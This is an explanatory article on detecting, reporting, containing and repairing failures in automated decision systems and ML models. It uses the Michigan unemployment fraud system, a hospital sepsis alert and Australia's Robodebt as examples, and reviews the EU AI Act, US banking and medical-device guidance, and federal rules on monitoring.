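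The state says that in most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In those cases, "wrong" means only that the fraud accusation was false.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases that staff had also handled, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), linked 72% of reversals to quarterly wage figures that the agency had averaged. If a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight, averaging the wages over all 13 weeks makes the worker appear to have earned $500 a week throughout the claim.

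A very small audit would have exposed the problem. If 85% of findings are wrong, ten chosen at random will contain eight or nine errors on average. But the auditor would have had to ask the employer or the claimant when the work took place. An auditor who only reread the file would have seen $500 a week and agreed with the computer. Involving investigators didn't solve the problem either, since 44% of the findings they had handled were also reversed. (The computer may have referred a different kind of case to them, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped.)

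Appeals can also make failures look more common than they are. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions outside the fraud review. The agency says that hearings often bring out facts it never had. Each reversal therefore needs a recorded reason, so that the agency can tell whether the cause was a faulty rule or missing evidence, such as a payslip.

Audits are weak at finding rare errors. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, an audit of 200 random cases has only an 18% chance of including an affected case. Complaints and outside scrutiny matter more for such faults. Outsiders also mattered in Michigan, even though MiDAS's errors were common. FOX 17 ran a series of reports on people falsely accused, and the state credited a member of Congress and others with drawing attention to the problems.

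### A report that someone can use

"The system got it wrong again" gives an engineer nothing to work with. A usable report lets someone else find the case, reproduce the output and search for similar ones. Here is how the analyst might have reported the van driver's application from the dealer's website:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213 |
| Time | 14 May, 10:20 |
| Model version | 3.2, with the dealer website's feed |
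| Inputs | Van driver, monthly income £38,000 |
| Output | 2% risk of default, no review |
| What the reporter expected | A much lower income and a risk above 10% |
| Harm | None yet, loan not paid out |
| Others who may be affected | Anyone who applied through the same website |

The software can fill in the first five fields, which saves the analyst time and prevents gaps, but a person has to fill in the other three. The last field matters most because it prompts a search of the whole feed after a complaint about one loan. Applicants who report a problem won't know the model version, so the public form should ask only what happened, when, and what they expected. Staff can add the rest.

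Reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of problems with medical devices often lack such details. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-based devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date and 30% didn't give the reporter's occupation. Reports on devices in general were also incomplete, but less so. Without a place or a date, nobody can tell whether a device is failing at one hospital or started failing after an update.

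The number of reports about a device doesn't show how dangerous it is. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. (The paper says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but the top four product codes in its table make up 82%.) Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people use each device. Many of the glucose reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The database has only two reports on a platform for watching patients' heart monitors remotely, but both say that it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Both were near misses, and a similar failure could kill someone.

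The categories were unreliable as well. The database contains two deaths, and according to the reports, the device was not to blame in either case. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which used reports up to August 2024, sorted the reports with a standard list of 27 types of device problem, which has a single category for all software problems. A reporting form therefore needs space for a free-text description as well as tick boxes.

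Even perfect incident reporting would miss some failures. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them are ill. The device is badly calibrated, but a doctor who saw only one of those patients would have no incident to report.

### Why people stay silent

Many people who encounter a failure don't recognise it. A refused applicant sees only their own decision and can't compare it with other applicants' decisions. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors who find a triage tool useless and stop looking at it. Nobody would report a malfunction, so the maker would never learn that the tool had failed.

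Others don't know where to send a report, or find it too much trouble. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were unsure where to report odd behaviour by a model, as opposed to a security flaw. They also saw few incentives to report incidents, and noted that some organisations gain by keeping unflattering information to themselves. Staff have a more personal reason to keep quiet, because an analyst who reports a bad loan she approved on the software's advice is also reporting her own mistake.

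It is hard to measure how many failures go unreported, but the antibiotic study gives some indication. The two teams expected most of the failures they had listed to happen at least once a month. If just one had happened that often, and staff had reported it every time, the hospitals would have had at least 36 reports of it in three years. They had 13 relevant reports across all the listed failures. Either the teams overestimated how often the failures would happen or most failures went unreported, and the study doesn't show which.

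Aviation deals with the fear of blame by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the regulator doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite this system and similar ones in hospitals as models for AI, because they collect information that might otherwise go unreported.

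When reports are confidential rather than anonymous, one trusted person knows who sent each report and can ask them what the screen showed. The maker of the glucose monitor noted in one sparse report that it had tried several times to reach the user and had no reply. The lender could have its compliance officer, who doesn't manage the analysts, receive the reports and remove the names before passing them on. In a team of four, colleagues may still guess who wrote a report, so the lender also has to promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, and keep that promise even when the mistake is expensive.

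## What happens after a failure is flagged?

A flag has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it. That person has to limit the harm while the cause is still unknown, then find the cause before anyone permanently changes the system. A fixed order of steps makes it harder to skip one under pressure.

For example, the analyst flagged application 48213, in which a van driver appeared to earn £38,000 a month. Suppose the car dealer's website opened on 22 April, and by 14 May the lender had approved 150 loans through it and paid out 140 of them.

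| Step | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Log the flag | 14 May, 10:20. The report gets a number, and the analyst hears who will deal with it. |
| Name an owner | 10:40. The duty manager gives it to one named person, the head of lending data. |
| Judge severity | 11:00. A search shows that typical incomes from the website are twelve times those from branches. All 150 loans may be affected, so the owner rates the failure as serious. |
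| Preserve evidence | 11:15. The data team copies the raw feed, the scores and the model version. |
| Contain | 11:30. The owner holds the ten unpaid loans and sends every new website application to an analyst. |
| Tell those affected | Afternoon. The ten waiting applicants learn that their loans are late, and why. |
| Find the cause | 15 May. The website asks for yearly income and puts the answer in a monthly field. |
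| Repair | 18 May. The dealer rewords the question, and the data team adds a check on any monthly income above £15,000. Nobody touches the model. |
| Retest | 20 May. The team corrects the 150 incomes from payslips and rescores the loans. Seventeen now need review, where the faulty scores had picked out two. A sample of branch loans gets the same scores as before. |
| Resume | 21 May. The head of credit risk, who took no part in the repair, returns website applications to the normal process. |
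| Add to the test data | The van driver's application joins the list of past failures. All 150 loans become eligible for the ordinary test set in November, once their outcomes are known. |

If a system is hurting people, staff should change the order, containing the failure first and copying the evidence minutes later. But if they repair the feed before copying it, they may overwrite the faulty records and be unable to tell which loans were affected.

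The payslips also matter because dividing every website income by 12, though quicker, would have created a new fault for any applicant who had typed in their monthly pay.

It is easy to forget to reply to the analyst who flagged the failure, but someone who never hears back has little reason to report the next one. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* makes a hospital's AI governance team responsible for telling clinicians that it has noted their concern and, where appropriate, what it has done.

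### How serious is it, and who may stop the system?

A failure's severity depends on how bad the harm is, how many people it can reach, whether it is still happening and whether anyone can undo it. The most serious of these factors should set the level, so a fault that could kill a patient is severe even if it is rare.

The table is an illustration. The levels and times are invented, and each organisation has to set its own.

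| Level | Example | First response | Contained within | Who may stop the system without further permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It recommends dangerous doses or cuts off benefit payments | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Anyone on duty |
| Serious | It makes wrong but reversible decisions about many people | 2 hours | The same day | The duty manager or the system's owner |
| Moderate | It makes a few errors, which staff are catching | 1 working day | 1 week | The system's owner |
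| Minor | It has a confusing label that has not affected any decision | 1 week | The next planned update | Nobody, so the owner asks the approval committee |

When staff are unsure which level applies, they should start at the higher one and lower it later if necessary. If the owner misses the response time, the flag should go to the next person up, because the owner may be on holiday or off for the weekend.

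The last column matters most. If a nurse has to find a director at three in the morning before she can stop a dangerous system, she won't meet the 15-minute target. The Federal Reserve similarly says that people who challenge a bank's models need expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to get things changed. Restarting a system should take more authority than stopping it. Anyone on duty may stop a dangerous system, but the owner and someone independent of the repair should both agree before it runs again.

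### Ways to contain a failure

Having people review every case takes much more staff time and doesn't guarantee correct decisions. The lender's analysts normally review 100 of 1,000 loans a month, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 500 hours and require about three more full-time analysts. Without them, the current analysts would have only three minutes per loan. The analysts also shouldn't see the faulty score, since they may follow it. Michigan's unemployment agency continued to make false fraud findings after it added investigators.

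Limiting the response to a narrower set of cases disrupts less of the normal process. The lender took only website applications out of that process, about 200 a month. But a narrow scope can miss affected cases. If a price-comparison site used the same form, its applicants would still be getting wrong scores.

Going back to the previous version works only if the new version caused the failure. An older model would have misread the website's incomes just as badly. It may also fail on inputs that didn't exist when its developers built it, and it may have been approved using test data from an earlier economy.

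The remaining option is a fallback, such as a paper form or a simple rule, but a fallback can do worse than the faulty model. Suppose a fault cuts the number of defaults the lender catches from 30 in 50 to 24. The manager switches the model off and brings back an old rule of reviewing everyone who missed a phone bill in the past year. In the earlier example, 40% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers had missed one, so the rule sends 115 loans to review and catches 20 defaults, four fewer than the faulty model. The lender won't find this out for six months.

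It could have learned this beforehand by running the rule on last year's loans. A fallback that depends on people also needs a rehearsal. If a ward's nurses stopped doing regular sepsis checks when the alerts were introduced, switching off the alerts leaves patients without either the alerts or the checks.

When a system is switched off, the safe default depends on what the system does. For debt collection, it is usually to stop collecting, but for benefits, it is to keep paying at the last correct rate, because a family can't go without money until the investigation ends.

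### Which repair fits which cause?

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities a model predicts but barely changes how it ranks cases. Retraining fits the same kind of model to newer data. A redesign changes what the model predicts or which inputs it uses, and withdrawal ends its use.

| What is wrong | How it usually shows | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The data supply has broken | Impossible or missing values, often from one source | Correct the data and leave the model alone |
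| The outcome has become more or less common | Ranking holds, but predictions are too low or too high overall | Recalibrate |
| The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Ranking gets worse on recent cases | Retrain on cases from after the change |
| An input or outcome no longer means what it did | Scores move with coding, billing or ordering habits | Redesign, or retrain if the new meaning is stable |
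| The system never worked, or has no legal basis | Failure from the first day | Withdraw |

*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The model suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to data-management software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers altered the inputs so that the model could work with both systems. Retraining on the new records alone would have thrown away years of good data.

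Other cases call for a redesign. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, a predictive model relied more on when a doctor ordered the test than on its result. Such a model depends on doctors' habits, so a new ordering routine can break it. In another study they cite, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, after changes to American billing codes. Recalibrating a model to the new records would have fitted it to the billing rules. Finlayson and colleagues suggest defining the disease from clinical data instead.

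Recalibration can be simple arithmetic. Suppose the lender's default rate doubles from 5% to 10% and defaulters look the same as before. The odds of default for every loan then rise by a factor of

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.11

A loan that scored 8% now scores about 16%, and one that scored 5% now scores 10%. The order of the loans doesn't change, but the review threshold is 10%, so an analyst now has to review every loan that used to score 5% or more. The lender has to find the staff or raise the threshold.

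Retraining takes longer, because the lender must wait for outcomes from after the change. Meanwhile, it can use an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output. The Federal Reserve lists overlays among the responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. For example, if tourism stops, the lender might send every hotel worker's application for review.

Updating a model with new data can also make it worse at cases it used to handle, such as rare diseases or small groups of patients. Guan and colleagues describe this as "catastrophic forgetting". The retest should therefore include groups that the repair wasn't meant to affect. Mixing older cases into the training data is one remedy for forgetting.

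### Retraining every year or only when needed

An organisation can also decide in advance when to make repairs, either on set dates or depending on what its monitors show. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared the two approaches on 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018, 20% of which defaulted. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and replayed the next nine years under four policies.

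Their triggered policy first measures how much the inputs differ from those of recent years. If the difference is small, it leaves the model unchanged. If the difference is moderate, it recalibrates the model only if calibration error is also high. If the difference is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if ranking or calibration has crossed an alarm threshold.

A recalibration counted as one unit of cost and a retraining as five. Instability is the average yearly change in AUROC, up or down, plus the same average for calibration error.

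| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy cost 73% less than yearly retraining, and its performance was slightly steadier. It retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. Those updates cost 7 units at the stated prices, so the total of 12 probably includes 5 for training the first model. Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made performance less steady, perhaps because each adjustment also fitted random variation in that year's data.

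The result is weaker than the headline saving suggests. Yearly retraining ranked borrowers better and was better calibrated. The triggered policy was more stable by 0.002, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only the years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining was steadier. A variant of the triggered policy with one fewer recalibration had a calibration error of 0.026 instead of 0.032, so the extra recalibration made performance steadier but calibration worse.

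The replay also gave the triggered policy two advantages a real lender wouldn't have. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same years on which they tested it. They also assumed that all of one year's outcomes were known before the next year's loans, though a loan made in December has had little time to default by January. The study is a preprint on one dataset, with assumed costs. It suggests that many scheduled retrainings may add little stability, but a lender with this many loans might be willing to pay for the better ranking.

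### How retraining can build the fault in

Automatic retraining, under either kind of policy, is dangerous when the data are wrong. Suppose nobody flagged the van driver's case, and a year later the team responded to rising losses by retraining the model on that year's loans. One in five of those loans came through the website with an income twelve times too high, so the model would learn from the wrong incomes.

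If a linear score used income as its only input, and the standard deviation of incomes were half their average, the weight on income would fall to about 3% of its correct value. This is because the people with falsely enormous incomes default about as often as everyone else, which makes income seem to predict almost nothing. The new model would then misjudge branch customers, whose data were correct. Correcting the website wouldn't restore the weight. A test set from the same year would also contain the false incomes, so the damaged model could easily outscore the old one on it.

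Wrong outcome labels are harder to spot than wrong income figures. If Michigan had trained a fraud model on its computer's unappealed findings, about 85% of the "fraud" cases would have been mislabelled. The model would have learned to repeat the false accusations, and they would have counted as correct answers on a test set drawn from the same files. A team should correct or exclude the faulty records before retraining, then test the retrained model on independently verified cases.

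### Correcting past decisions

Repairing a system doesn't help people who have already received wrong decisions, so the lender also has to find every case affected since the fault began on 22 April, not just those since it was flagged. It then recalculates each decision using the correct data and the model version in use at the time, to separate the fault's effect from that of later changes to the model.

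In the example, 15 loans had skipped a review they should have had. Suppose the lender had already paid out 14 of them. About 30% of reviewed loans default, so the lender can expect about four of the 14 to default. It can check that the borrowers can afford the payments and offer a longer term without a fee. Demanding the money back would punish them for the lender's mistake.

If the fault had made incomes look too low, the lender would have wrongly refused some applicants. It would have to contact them, offer them a new decision and correct anything it had passed to a credit agency. It couldn't wait for them to complain, just as Michigan couldn't have relied on appeals to uncover its false fraud findings.

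### Michigan switches off an alert

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020, soon after nurses complained. A standing committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI had the authority to stop the alerts. Neither of the two papers that describe the episode reports that the committee measured the model's accuracy first.

Stopping was a reasonable choice even without that measurement. Wong and colleagues, who studied 24 hospitals, point out that many hospitals' responses to a sepsis alert assume a bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert could prompt the wrong response to COVID-19. Alerts were also still rising five weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, when they had reached 1,504 a day across the hospitals.

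The hospital also risked little by switching the model off, since it had performed poorly there even before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an evaluation at a large academic centre in which the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Doctors and nurses were also still watching the patients. But neither account of the switch-off reports what happened to sepsis patients afterwards, so the episode shows that a hospital can stop a system quickly, but not whether stopping it helped.

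### Robodebt keeps running

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated process, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits with no income in the second, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Michigan's agency made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

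Recalibration could not have fixed this, because the rule was wrong from the start. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that the averaging "did not accord with legislation". The proposal ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem.

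The pilot's results also warned that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Royal Commission findings excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. Staff raised concerns in 2016, but briefings to the minister left those concerns out. According to a January 2017 summary of a whistle-blower's claims, officers weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

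The department paused the scheme that month and worked on recipients' experience of the process, but kept the averaging. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in the other department who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people.

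Tribunal rulings didn't stop the scheme either. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The government didn't appeal against these decisions or change the scheme because of them. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister gives the first figure as 424.

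A ruling could settle one person's debt, but the same calculation kept producing others. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that these deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but not of the whole scheme. In terms of the procedure above, the department kept closing flags without looking for other cases with the same cause.

The comparison with Michigan is limited because one hospital gave up almost nothing by switching off an alert, whereas stopping Robodebt meant giving up savings that the government had already put in its budget. This is a reason to give the power to stop a system to someone who doesn't have to meet its savings target. Severity levels and response times would have done little on their own, because officials concealed the problem.

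To supply the missing steps, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback, and that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommends that the agency pause recovery of a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. This would limit the harm to that person even before anyone knows whether the whole system is at fault. Under Robodebt, the department automatically withheld part of people's benefits if they had not arranged repayment within 28 days. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

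The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. That was two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law, and more than two and a half years after the first Carney ruling. In 2020 it cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had complained. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

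## What do the rules require, and how far do organisations comply?

Regulators now ask organisations to adopt some of these practices. The main rules are the European Union's AI Act, American guidance for banks and for makers of medical devices, and a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies. None of them sets a maximum age for test data. They mostly call for data that represent the people the system will affect, and then for monitoring after launch, which covers recent cases.

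| Rules | Who has to act | Do they bind? | Test data before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, and deployers to a lesser extent | Yes, but most of these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Representative | The provider monitors performance for the system's lifetime |
| US banking guidance | Banks, mainly those with assets above $30 billion | No | May include a test on later cases | The bank compares outputs with outcomes and keeps monitoring |
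| US medical-device guidance | Manufacturers | No, although a manufacturer has to follow a change plan once the regulator has authorised it | Representative | Mostly recommendations, apart from a duty to report injuries and malfunctions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Yes, within the government | Must reflect expected real-world results | The agency monitors performance and harm |

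### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers foreign organisations if people in the EU use their systems' output. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they do, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

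Five of the Act's articles cover most of the loop from testing to repair.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| 20 | Provider | If the system seems to break the Act's rules, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and monitor it in use. If it may be dangerous, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities |
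| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't mention the age of test data. The Act also defines "testing data" as only the data used to check a system before it goes on the market or into use (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A provider could therefore launch a credit model in 2028 after testing it on loans from 2022, if the borrowers of 2022 still represent those of 2028. They probably wouldn't be representative if a fifth of borrowers in 2028 applied through car dealers' websites and none did in 2022.

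Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate after launch whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, including accuracy. The original test set can't show this, so the article in effect requires recent performance data. It doesn't specify how often to test, how large a sample to use or how far performance may fall. The monitoring only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a provider that checked a low-volume system once a year might well comply.

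The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended Act instead gives it until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. That deadline leaves providers of credit models three months to use the template before their other duties begin. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its own guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide identifies ageing training data as a cause of performance problems and recommends automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests.

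Banks and makers of some regulated products can build this monitoring into systems that other EU laws already require. National authorities can demand full access to a provider's training and test data, so a provider that tested its system on old loan data may have to explain why.

### When do the duties start?

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of them because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready. Lawyers and trackers disagree about whether it also postponed Articles 72 and 73.

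Under the amended Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with a few exceptions. One is Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus has therefore postponed Articles 10, 20 and 26, which are in those sections, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

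But Section 1 of Chapter III contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk. The European Commission gave national governments this explanation in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). It said that duties outside the postponed sections may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". Its example was Article 86, on a person's right to an explanation of a decision, but the same reasoning covers Articles 72 and 73.

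Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* instead treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. This fits the date in Article 113 but doesn't explain how a system can be high-risk before the article that classifies it as high-risk applies. The Commission's reading is more convincing. It comes from a presentation about the draft law, not from a court, but the final law kept the relevant structure. Articles 72 and 73 are therefore formally in force but probably bind nobody until December 2027 at the earliest.

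Many high-risk systems will remain exempt for longer because, under Article 111, a system already on the market when the postponed duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for private lenders have no such deadline. If a lender buys a credit model in November 2027 and the model's design does not change significantly, the provider may never have to monitor it under the Act.

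This exemption is badly suited to ageing systems because it favours those that nobody updates, which are the most likely to fall behind current conditions. It may also discourage repairs. A small recalibration probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but a larger repair might, so a provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to delay a redesign.

### What counts as a serious incident?

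Under Article 73, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. The provider only has to report them if they lead to one of the four harms. If the lender's model starts missing half of all defaults instead of 30%, the lender loses money, but the provider probably has nothing to report. The provider probably does have to file a report if the model starts refusing people because of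 their ethnic origin.

The deadline depends on the harm.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (broadly, one that harms people in several EU countries) | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider has to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. If a benefits office learns on 1 March that its software has been unlawfully cutting off foreign nationals' benefits, it has to tell the provider immediately, and the provider's report is due by 16 March even if nobody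 has found the cause.

The reporting period starts when someone becomes aware of the incident, not when the harm begins. A lender that waits six months for outcomes could discover in July that its system began discriminating in January and still report on time. If an organisation never checks its outcomes, the reporting period might never start. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is supposed to prevent this, so incident reporting depends heavily on how well providers monitor their systems.

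Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider must investigate and correct the fault, but until it has told the authorities, it can't change the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Copying the faulty feed before repairing it also preserves evidence of the cause.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already covers deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to providers of credit or benefits software if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it usually reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

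The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. The draft describes incident reporting as an early-warning system for harmful patterns. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026, so providers still have only the draft to work from.

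### American banks

In April 2026 three regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. Unlike the AI Act, the new guidance deals directly with how a model performs over time.

It describes three checks that suit an ageing model. An out-of-time test could show before approval that a model built on one year's loans works poorly on the next year's. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the lender predicted that 5% of June's loans would default and 10% have done so by December, the lender has to ask whether the model needs recalibrating. Ongoing monitoring covers changes that may make the model unsuitable, such as new products, different customers, new market conditions or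 less relevant data. For example, the lender could review its model when it extends its longest loan from three years to seven.

Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year. The current guidance sets no schedule for any of these checks, and their frequency depends on the model, its importance and the data available. A bank with an urgent business need can even use a model before validating it, if it gives more attention to the model's limits and perhaps restricts its use. This flexibility suits a bank with hundreds of minor models, but it also makes inconvenient checks easier to put off.

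The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many models or on complex ones.

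The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a large bank's credit-scoring model but not an assistant that drafts letters to its borrowers. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, so lenders now have general guidance instead of a text specific to credit scoring.

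Software that follows fixed rules is also outside the guidance unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. The AI Act has a similar gap, since it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The averaging behind Robodebt was simple arithmetic, and Michigan's fraud system was not a modern model trained on past cases. Both might fall outside both definitions, yet together they led to unlawful debts or false fraud findings against hundreds of thousands of people. An organisation that monitors only what counts as "AI" or a "model" could miss failures like these.

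### American medical devices and federal agencies

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Waiting for that review can delay repairs to an ageing model. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get some changes authorised in advance. The current FDA guidance on these plans dates from August 2025.

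In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to recalibrate it when the infection becomes more or less common. The plan would specify which patients the new version will be tested on, the minimum performance it must reach, and what happens if it fails. The manufacturer could then make the change without another submission, as long as it stayed within the plan.

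A plan makes a device easier to update but doesn't oblige anyone to update it. A manufacturer without a plan can leave its model unchanged for years, as long as it meets its other duties. In its guidance, the FDA asks for test data that represent the intended patients and stay separate from the training data.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, including recommendations on monitoring performance. The draft was not final in September 2025, when the FDA asked the public how to detect and respond to changes in performance, including those caused by data drift. This suggests the agency recognised the problem but had not settled on a method. Even final FDA guidance normally consists of recommendations rather than requirements.

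Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report, within 10 working days, deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These rules weren't designed for gradual decline in a model's performance. If its predictions get slightly worse for every patient each year, there may be no single case that looks like an incident.

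Federal agencies have stricter written rules. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use in a way that reflects expected real-world results, assess their impact, monitor them and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using any system that still doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

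The memorandum makes the deployer mainly responsible, rather than the provider, and it includes the power to stop a system, which was missing in Robodebt. But it applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a state unemployment office like Michigan's, which can cause just as much harm.

### How much monitoring do organisations do?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, because those duties don't apply yet. The guidance for American banks isn't binding, so strictly speaking they can't comply with it or breach it. The best evidence of what organisations do therefore comes from public documents and from people who test and monitor AI systems.

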